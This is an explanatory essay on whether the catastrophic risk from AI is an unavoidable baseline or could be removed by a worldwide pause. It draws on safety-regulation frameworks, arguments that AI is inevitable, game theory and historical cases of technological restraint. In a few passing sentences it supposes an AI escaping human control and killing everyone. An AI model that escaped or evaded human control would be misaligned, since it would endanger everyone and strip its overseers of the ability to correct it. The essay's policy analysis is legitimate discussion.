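# Accepting a Baseline Risk from AI or Pausing Its Development Worldwide

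## What irreducible risk and a global pause mean

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They and their critics disagree about how much of that risk is avoidable. One view is that somebody will build advanced AI whatever others decide, so part of the risk is unavoidable, and it is sensible to accept that part and work on reducing the rest. The opposing view is that the risk comes from choosing to develop AI, and that governments could remove most of it by stopping development worldwide until they know how to make the technology safe.

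As of December 2026, people within the AI companies also disagree. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend), agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as Mok recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed him. But on December 6 Amodei wrote that American companies should not pause unless China did too. He gave a worldwide pause a "very low" chance and added "but we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only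 pause AI development if China does* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by calling for a global governance framework, and in the remarks quoted it neither accepted nor rejected a pause. President Donald Trump has rejected such calls, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge, as The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports.

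### Whose baseline?

Safety engineers treat risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. When the harm is a catastrophe, the argument is mostly about likelihood. An actor's *baseline risk* is the chance of catastrophe that remains whatever that actor does. Its *marginal risk* is the additional chance that would not exist without it. *Irreducible risk* is the part of the total risk that no available action by anyone could remove.

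People slide easily from "baseline" to "irreducible", and an example shows why they should not. The numbers are invented.

| Who stops | Chance of catastrophe | Risk removed by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | none |
| One company | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| All democracies | 8% | 2 points |
| Everyone | 1% | 9 points |

The baseline is 9.5% for the company, 8% for the democracies and 1% for the world as a whole, so the term "baseline risk" is meaningful only when the speaker names an actor. A director of the company can correctly say that most of the danger is outside the company's control, but it would be wrong to call most of it irreducible, because a larger group could remove nearly all of it. Only the last 1% is irreducible, such as the risk from a secret project that no inspector finds.

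The lowest achievable risk depends on which options are "available". If one great power will never agree to stop, nobody can choose the bottom row, and the lowest achievable risk is 8%. Trying to negotiate a global pause may still be worthwhile. Suppose that negotiations have a one in ten chance of stopping everyone and do no harm if they fail. They then reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points on average, which is more than the company achieves by stopping alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and argues that developers and governments can make the risk very small, though never zero.

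Published work on AI risk also uses "baseline" in other senses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), it means the risk without language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Analysts first estimate, for example, how often a cyberattack would succeed without AI, and then how much a model would add. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no such baseline, since they can't happen without the AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists other possible baselines, including human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model. The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a new model is judged to add. The whole danger of losing control of the model counts as added risk when the baseline is a world without AI, but almost none of it does when the baseline is a rival's equally dangerous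 model.

Some companies' safety policies already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. Each such step adds little risk relative to the current baseline, but then becomes part of the next company's baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. Outsiders may struggle to check whether this is happening because developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes AI models already on the market, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* documents.

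It is also doubtful that each company's share of the risk is small. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, puts the number of leading developers at three to ten, so simply dividing the risk equally would give each between a tenth and a third of the total. But this division doesn't work when the dangers overlap. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2%, and removing one developer would lower it only to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk therefore looks smaller when the others are more reckless.

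### Negligible, tolerable and unacceptable risk

Showing that a risk is irreducible does not settle whether to accept it. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says that some "irreducible risks" may be too serious to permit, whatever the economic consequences. In that paper, "irreducible" means that the risk cannot be reduced while the activity continues, but the regulator can still forbid the activity.

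The framework behind that remark comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain. It sorts risks into three regions. People treat broadly acceptable risks as negligible. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Between the two are tolerable risks, which people put up with for the sake of a benefit. A tolerable risk must be assessed on the best available evidence, kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and reviewed periodically in case new knowledge or techniques allow it to be reduced further.

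For risks of death HSE gives figures:

- One in a million a year, for any individual, marks the edge of the broadly acceptable region.
- One in 1,000 a year is the upper limit for workers.
- One in 10,000 a year is the upper limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society".
- An accident that kills 50 people or more at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

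HSE describes these as guidelines to apply with common sense, and most industries do far better. The annual death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. HSE based the 50-death criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. It says the criterion may not suit very different hazards. In 2025 HSE was moving the framework to new web pages but did not intend to change its principles.

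The "reasonably practicable" standard favours safety. A firm must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than its benefit is still required.

If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, and the invented 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, each person on Earth faces a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. Even the invented 1% risk that remains after a worldwide stop comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. But the limit comes from a system that relies on conditions AI only partly meets.

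One of those conditions is a regulator with power over whoever creates the danger. HSE holds the organisation that creates a risk legally responsible for controlling it, and certain hazardous work needs HSE's consent before it can begin. No regulator has that power over AI developers in every country. Several developers have written voluntary safety frameworks, but some commitments go further than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, the frameworks differ on whether a company commits to deleting a dangerous model or only to pausing development.

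HSE can also calculate risk from recorded deaths. It used deaths caused by gas in Great Britain between 1994 and 1999 to estimate an annual risk to the public of 1 in 1.51 million. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, as a stand-in for the harm it might cause. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past data, as an actuary can with a mortality table.

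Bounded harm is the hardest condition to replace. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may stop adding safeguards once their cost is grossly disproportionate. But ALARP does not seem to help here, because it weighs cost against harm, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Treating the harm as finite sets a limit on cost, but a high one. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth £8,000 trillion, and reducing the chance of losing them by one in a million is worth £8 billion. On such figures, a very expensive delay would still be reasonably practicable, unless the delay itself caused deaths on a comparable scale.

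Tolerability is a useful idea even without the numbers. Tolerating a risk from AI, in HSE's sense, means taking it for a benefit while continuing to reduce it and staying ready to withdraw permission, which is different from merely resigning oneself to it.

### Risks run once and risks run every year

HSE's limits are annual rates. They suit a chemical plant, which is dangerous every year it operates, but fit less well with a danger that comes mostly at one moment. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A *state risk* comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* is concentrated around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly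 all cognitive work.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a tradeoff in delaying AI. More time for alignment research can lower the step risk, but each extra year adds to the state risk from natural hazards and other human technologies. If the state risk is *s* a year, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For illustration, suppose the step risk is 10% and ten years of safety work would halve it. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, the wait adds a risk of about 1%, and the total falls from 10% to about 6%. With a state risk of 1% a year, the wait adds almost 10%, and the total rises to about 14%. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about a pause because they estimate the other risks differently.

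*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The danger of the operation represents the step risk, and the danger of leaving the illness untreated represents the state risk.

The risk from AI is partly a state risk, meaning one that continues for as long as a situation lasts. A widely available model that helps people make weapons is a danger every year it remains available. A pause also carries a state risk, because one of the parties may break it in any year.

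### From pacing to a halt

People who call for restraint ask for very different amounts of it. The mildest form is *pacing*, which slows the growth of capabilities but "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One method is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that a law might begin with 60 to 90 days.

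A company can also pause some of its own work. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. Such a pause can be narrower than it sounds, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this one would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he said his model somewhat understates the delay. He also estimated that the 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

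Lifland wants more than pacing. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China serious intent, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

A *global pause* is a binding stop, in all relevant countries, to making frontier AI more capable. It lasts either for a fixed time or until the parties meet stated conditions, and it does not have to affect models already in use. A *halt* is a global pause with no fixed end date. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues for stopping over slowing by comparing the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Braking from 90 km/h to 50 does not avert the danger when the driver has no idea where the edge is.

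These proposals differ in who has to act and how much must stop. A single company can adopt a waiting period immediately. Limits across the democracies would probably need help from governments, and a global pause needs rivals to agree and to believe one another. In the invented example, each larger group has a lower baseline risk but is harder to assemble.

### What would have to stop

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier moves. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were on it when Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, and both are now far behind. A treaty that banned work "at the frontier" would have to specify a level of capability or find a quantity that inspectors can measure.

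The usual candidate is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and places stricter duties on the provider. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that number in about twelve days of continuous running. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but they recommend it as a first filter to pick out the models that need a closer look, because developers and regulators can measure it easily and forecast it early in a project.

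A compute limit becomes less effective over time because of *algorithmic progress*, which means improvements in method that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed every year (a rate chosen for illustration), a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of a ten-year pause would take about 10²² at the end. A limit fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP would still block the largest projects, but it would no longer block the capability it was meant to prevent.

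## The argument that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

If better methods weaken any limit on computing power, a ban may only postpone the capabilities that governments want to prevent. Some people go further and argue that nobody can stop advanced AI. Amodei makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, months before he called on the industry to slow down. He calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. He thinks its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor.

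Amodei makes the argument in a single paragraph. Set out as premises, it leads first to a prediction:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, and anyone with enough data and computing power can follow it.
2. If one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast.
3. If all companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
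4. Nobody can get those countries to stop, because the technology is worth too much to them and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.
5. Therefore somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any company or group of democracies decides.

Three more steps lead from the prediction to a decision about risk:

6. Since somebody will build it anyway, a careful developer who refuses to take part removes little of the danger.
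7. Catastrophe is less likely if careful developers stay in front than if reckless ones do.
8. Therefore careful developers should go ahead, reduce the risk as far as they can and accept the rest.

Amodei's plan follows the last three steps, though he does not write them out. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment, which would slow those states for a few years. The democracies could then use their lead to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to stay ahead. He thinks there is a good chance that safety research will produce useful results in time, so he would have people accept a smaller risk than that of an unrestrained race.

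The premises about rival companies and authoritarian countries both concern what happens when some developers stop and others don't. Both could be true, and a worldwide stop could still work. To rule that out, Amodei also needs the premise that nobody can get authoritarian countries to stop, which he defends briefly. He cites the value of the technology and the lack of enforcement, and says he cannot see how anyone would convince those countries. This is a forecast about diplomacy and inspection, and it could be wrong even if he is right about everything technical.

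The simple recipe is also in some tension with Amodei's plan. A simple recipe can still need a scarce ingredient, and his plan works only if computing power is one. He describes export controls on chips as simple measures that "appear to mostly just work", though he doubts that they can delay a determined country by more than a few years, because it will eventually make its own chips. His own account therefore implies that a group of democracies can influence when their rivals get powerful AI. If the democracies stopped development for the whole of their lead, the world would get a pause of up to a few years. Amodei would rather they used the lead to build more carefully, but that is a judgement about how best to use the time and does not follow from inevitability.

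The other obstacle he describes is political. AI can earn trillions of dollars a year, he writes, and American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest controls his company proposed. This is weaker evidence that restraint is impossible than that it is hard to achieve, since the same policymakers could change their minds.

### Eventually, soon, or in roughly its present form

People who say that somebody will build advanced AI may mean any of three things:

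- **Eventually.** Somebody will build it at some point, as long as science continues.
- **Soon.** Somebody will build it within a few years, whatever governments do.
- **In roughly its present form.** Somebody will build it much as companies do now, by training very large neural networks whose workings even their makers only partly understand.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Amodei's remark about the transistor supports "eventually". He adds that AI may have been inevitable since humans learned to control fire, hundreds of thousands of years ago, so something inevitable in this sense can still arrive at very different times. His point that other companies would be nearly as fast supports "soon". The simplicity of the recipe supports "in roughly its present form", because competitors will copy a method they know works.

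Even if advanced AI is inevitable, its risk may depend on when and how it is built. Suppose that building it now with present methods carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that building it in thirty years with well-understood methods would carry a 2% chance. Proving that AI will come eventually would then establish only that the 2% is unavoidable. The other eight percentage points depend on whether anyone can delay it. Now suppose that developers could also choose a different design today that carries a 4% chance. They could then avoid six of the ten percentage points by choosing that design, even if nobody can change the date.

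To show that people must accept the risk of AI as companies now build it, the argument must establish that nobody can delay AI long enough to make it safer and that nobody can get the builders to use a safer design. The weaker claim that someone will eventually build advanced AI would be enough only if extra time and other designs did nothing to lower the risk. But this claim is by far the easiest of the three to defend, and most general arguments about technology support only this one.

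### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) set out the *technological completion conjecture*, which states that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. A society can neglect the direct route to a capability for a long time, but it may still gain that capability indirectly. General progress in instruments and understanding may also make the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

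That mechanism is a serious problem for a permanent ban on AI. If a capability gets cheaper to build every decade, the number of people who could build it keeps growing, and so does the policing a ban requires.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be the second kind of exception, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming what they set out to prove.

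The conjecture also does not specify when a capability will be obtained. Bostrom notes that one can accept a large role for technology in history and still think the Industrial Revolution might have happened elsewhere, much later or never. And obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

Ten years later, Bostrom (2019) applied this to dangerous inventions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He considered giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising", since it would mean stopping inventive work everywhere, and thought that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He saw more promise in giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. His example was laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs and would at best make nuclear power slightly cheaper. Although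 his conjecture gives the inevitability argument its best support, he thought it worthwhile to slow dangerous technologies down. Even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, he argued, the order would matter, because a defence is worth more if it arrives before the weapon.

### Simultaneous invention

A more empirical argument starts from how often several people invent the same thing at once. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use this pattern to defend a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare technological development to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley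 floor.

People who argue that advanced AI is inevitable cite good examples of inventions made independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the smelting process that the aluminium industry still uses. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining.

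Barnett and colleagues add that isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, despite having developed separately from Spain for more than 10,000 years. The paper's modern example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, only two years earlier.

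This is strong evidence that a single inventor seldom makes much difference. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. The same seems to hold for AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic had comparable models within about a year. So the premise that others would build advanced AI nearly as fast looks sound if one company stops and the rest continue.

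But Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray all wanted to invent and were free to do so, so their cases cannot show what happens when governments forbid everyone to work on something. The sample is also skewed, because it includes only inventions that somebody made. And the aluminium process needed little more than a laboratory and an electric current, whereas a large AI model needs many specialised chips, which may be easier to control.

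### Mechanize and the technologies that people gave up

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held some technologies back, but they argue that this is easy when a good substitute exists. Countries that restricted nuclear power, for example, could burn coal and gas instead. They think a better test is a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to stop them. They also list controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but did not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, a policy that collapsed within five years.

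They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. But they reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This narrows their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which they say attempts at prevention will fail to stop.

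The failed controls are not a close match for a halt to AI, because in each case governments were trying to stop the spread of technology that already existed. Encryption software, for example, costs almost nothing to copy. Stopping the next generation of AI is a different task, at least while nobody has built it and building it requires enormous data centres. Once a developer publishes a finished model, stopping its spread is much more like controlling encryption.

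In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers the essay point by point. He names its position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will go to hell, because he thinks the position similarly relieves people of blame for what they do. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions and that the same idea often occurs to several people at once, but he denies that this fixes which inventions a society will pursue. The Aztecs knew the wheel and put it on toys, but they never used it for transport, even in handcarts. The Romans made a concrete so durable that nobody could reproduce it until recently. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states with complex bureaucracies, and solved their problems in other ways.

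The example of the wheel also supports the view that advanced AI is inevitable. Spain had wheels, ships and guns, and it conquered the Aztecs. Inevitability arguments rest largely on competition between societies, and a society can safely neglect a useful technology only until a rival arrives with it. Drago's example does not show that a great power could give up AI while another went ahead.

Drago's objection to the narrower rule is better. He points out that Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, then limit the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. If people judge how decisive an advantage was by whether anyone built the technology, no case can count against the rule. Testing it requires asking how valuable the technology seemed at the time to the people who gave it up.

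Drago's positive case is more about what form AI takes than when it arrives. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power for years before these sources could compete with fossil fuels, and some of that power is now as cheap as power from fossil fuels. He thinks people could do something similar for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, or for systems that far exceed humans in one narrow field. He and Mechanize disagree mainly about whether such systems could compete with general AI, and he concedes that he cannot guarantee they could. If they could, the claim that advanced AI will be built "in roughly its present form" would be false, even if it were built "soon".

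### When the belief helps to bring about the outcome

Drago also argues that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling. He says that AI companies are short of talented researchers, and that telling researchers the outcome is certain is an effective way to recruit them. The Mechanize essay does end with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago says that if the founders really thought the outcome was certain, they would not need to do anything to bring it about.

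This last step does not follow, because people can think an outcome is certain and still want to profit from it or see it sooner. But Barnett and colleagues say the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and if their company can hasten it, the date is not fixed.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men launched OpenAI with others that December. The message became public through a lawsuit between them and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

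Altman had a point, since Google already owned DeepMind, then one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world, but acting on it added a competitor. Drago thinks general AI was brought decades closer by decisions that include OpenAI's founding, with donors who expected no return, and the release of ChatGPT, which most people at the company did not expect to succeed. Nobody can check a figure of decades. It is easier to believe that these decisions moved the date by some years, and even that would undermine the claim that general AI will arrive soon whatever anyone chooses.

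A simple model of two rival states shows when the belief that advanced AI will be built anyway can be self-fulfilling. Each state can stop or race. The numbers are invented and represent the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Stopping is better when *p* is above two thirds. Two states with these values will both stop if each is fairly confident that the other will stop, and both will race if each thinks the other will race. A leader who announces that the rival will never stop therefore makes a race more likely, even though both sides would prefer to avoid it.

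If the winner expects to dominate the other side, the value of racing alone might rise from 3 to 5. Racing would then be worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so each state would race whatever it believed about the other. Only an agreement that penalises cheating could help. The charge that the belief is self-fulfilling is therefore right if governments mostly fear AI, but not if they mostly want to win with it. A government that wants to win moves closer to the first case if it comes to think its own AI might escape its control even if it won.

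The race for the atomic bomb is a real example of mistaken beliefs about a rival. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and if ten more years of study could have settled the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have decided to take the risk for fear that Hitler would not wait. In fact Germany was nowhere near a bomb, as Allied investigators learned from captured documents in late 1944. The project continued, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined it out of fear of a German bomb, left.

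### How often people have held back

Historical cases can test the narrower rule if they are chosen by what people at the time expected from the technology. The research group AI Impacts uses a helpful standard in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but left it alone because it would have harmed others.

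Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions weapons meant to spread radioactive dust, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Teller's unbuilt bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, take nuclear weapons as proof that control fails. Controls did not prevent the first bomb, but they probably helped keep the number of nuclear powers small. For AI, keeping the number small would be enough only if the few who went ahead did so safely.

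Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember weapons that exist better than ones nobody built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But many of his cases would fail the AI Impacts standard. Early electric cars had poor batteries, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas himself says that only a few cases reflect real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

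Five well-documented episodes give a better idea of what restraint has achieved.

**Nuclear tests.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. All three gave up valuable tests, because their designers were still learning to make hydrogen bombs smaller and more powerful, but each kept the weapons it had. The moratorium lasted almost three years, without inspections. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and within about two months it set off more than fifty explosions, including the largest in history. Arms-control specialists call such a resumption by one party *breakout*. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union, with an underground test. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States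 would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

The later history is more encouraging. A 1963 treaty limited these countries to underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990. The United States tested in 1992 and China in 1996, and each then went at least 25 years without another test. By then they had decades of data and could rely increasingly on computer simulation, so they gave up much less by stopping.

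**Biological weapons.** President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 because they were worth little to a country with a nuclear arsenal and his government did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

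No episode better supports Amodei's premise that an authoritarian state would keep going. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme when it learned the truth, and its renunciation has lasted more than half a century. It could maintain its renunciation because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, but a country that gave up AI might have no such substitute.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, in case they created new pathogens. The experiments had obvious scientific value, and a biotechnology industry was about to emerge. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter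 containment for more dangerous experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms failed to appear. Human insulin from engineered bacteria won American approval in 1982. The pause changed how biologists did the work and delayed them very little. But only a small community had to agree, its members depended heavily on public grants, and no government thought it was losing a race.

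**Cloning and inherited gene editing.** Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people. Nearly thirty years later there is no verified case of a cloned human being, although scientists cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018. The capability advanced while people declined to use it, as Bostrom's distinction allows. Few people had much to gain from human cloning, which offered most infertile couples little that other treatments did not. The method was also inefficient, as Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts.

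Restraint over gene editing broke down sooner. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to make heritable changes to embryos until scientists had resolved questions of safety and society had broadly agreed. Less than three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made such work a crime. Editing embryos could prevent some inherited diseases, but screening them already does so for most couples. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing. He Jiankui's defiance did not end the restraint of others, partly because he could harm only a few children. A single developer who defied a pause on superintelligence might do enough harm to defeat the purpose of the pause.

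**Gain-of-function research.** Some virologists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly to study them. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, though laboratories with other funding could continue. Supporters thought the research could help predict pandemics and critics doubted it, but nobody expected it to bring wealth or military power. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky proposals one by one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

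No great power in these episodes gave up for decades something it expected to give it a quick and decisive advantage over a rival. Restraint lasted longest where there was little to gain or a substitute was available, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. Nuclear testing comes closest to AI in its value to the participants, and they refrained from it for less than three years. On this evidence, a permanent worldwide ban on AI would be unprecedented.

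The same record gives much less support to the claims that advanced AI will be built "soon" and "in roughly its present form". Rivals in the middle of the Cold War stopped valuable nuclear tests for almost three years without any inspections. Biologists changed how they worked before anyone had been hurt. Three years was a short time in the development of nuclear weapons, but it could be a long time for AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and a three-year delay would more than double that time.

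Maas also warns on Verfassungsblog against drawing too much comfort from the past. Countries found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, promised uncertain rewards and earned nothing during development. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. In 2022, Maas judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. That is still true of most of them, since companies earn large revenues from each generation of models and several companies compete. Public opinion may be changing. Amodei says the public is much more worried about AI than policymakers are, though he thinks some of its worries are misplaced.

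AI may in one respect be easier to give up than the technologies in these cases, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would kill its builders and their families along with everyone else. A government that believed in the danger would therefore have a selfish reason to stop, whereas the AI Impacts standard covers people who sacrifice a benefit to spare others. The Soviet leaders who expanded their biological weapons programme had no comparable reason, because they expected any victims to be their enemies. Most governments do not yet see AI in this way, and until they do, the premise that authoritarian countries would keep going is much more plausible.

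## The argument that the risk is worth taking even if AI could be stopped

Even if governments could stop superintelligence, that would not mean they should. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today may be better off taking a large risk than going without superintelligence. He is answering writers who compare AI development to Russian roulette, and also Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban.

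Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who, unlike someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette, is already in danger. Without bypass surgery, the patient may live for some months, with a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table, but offers many more years if it succeeds. He argues that humanity's position is similar because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

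Someone who accepts this argument would run the risk from AI even if they could remove it. The argument therefore does not depend on AI development being inevitable, and the risk could be tolerable even if it can be reduced.

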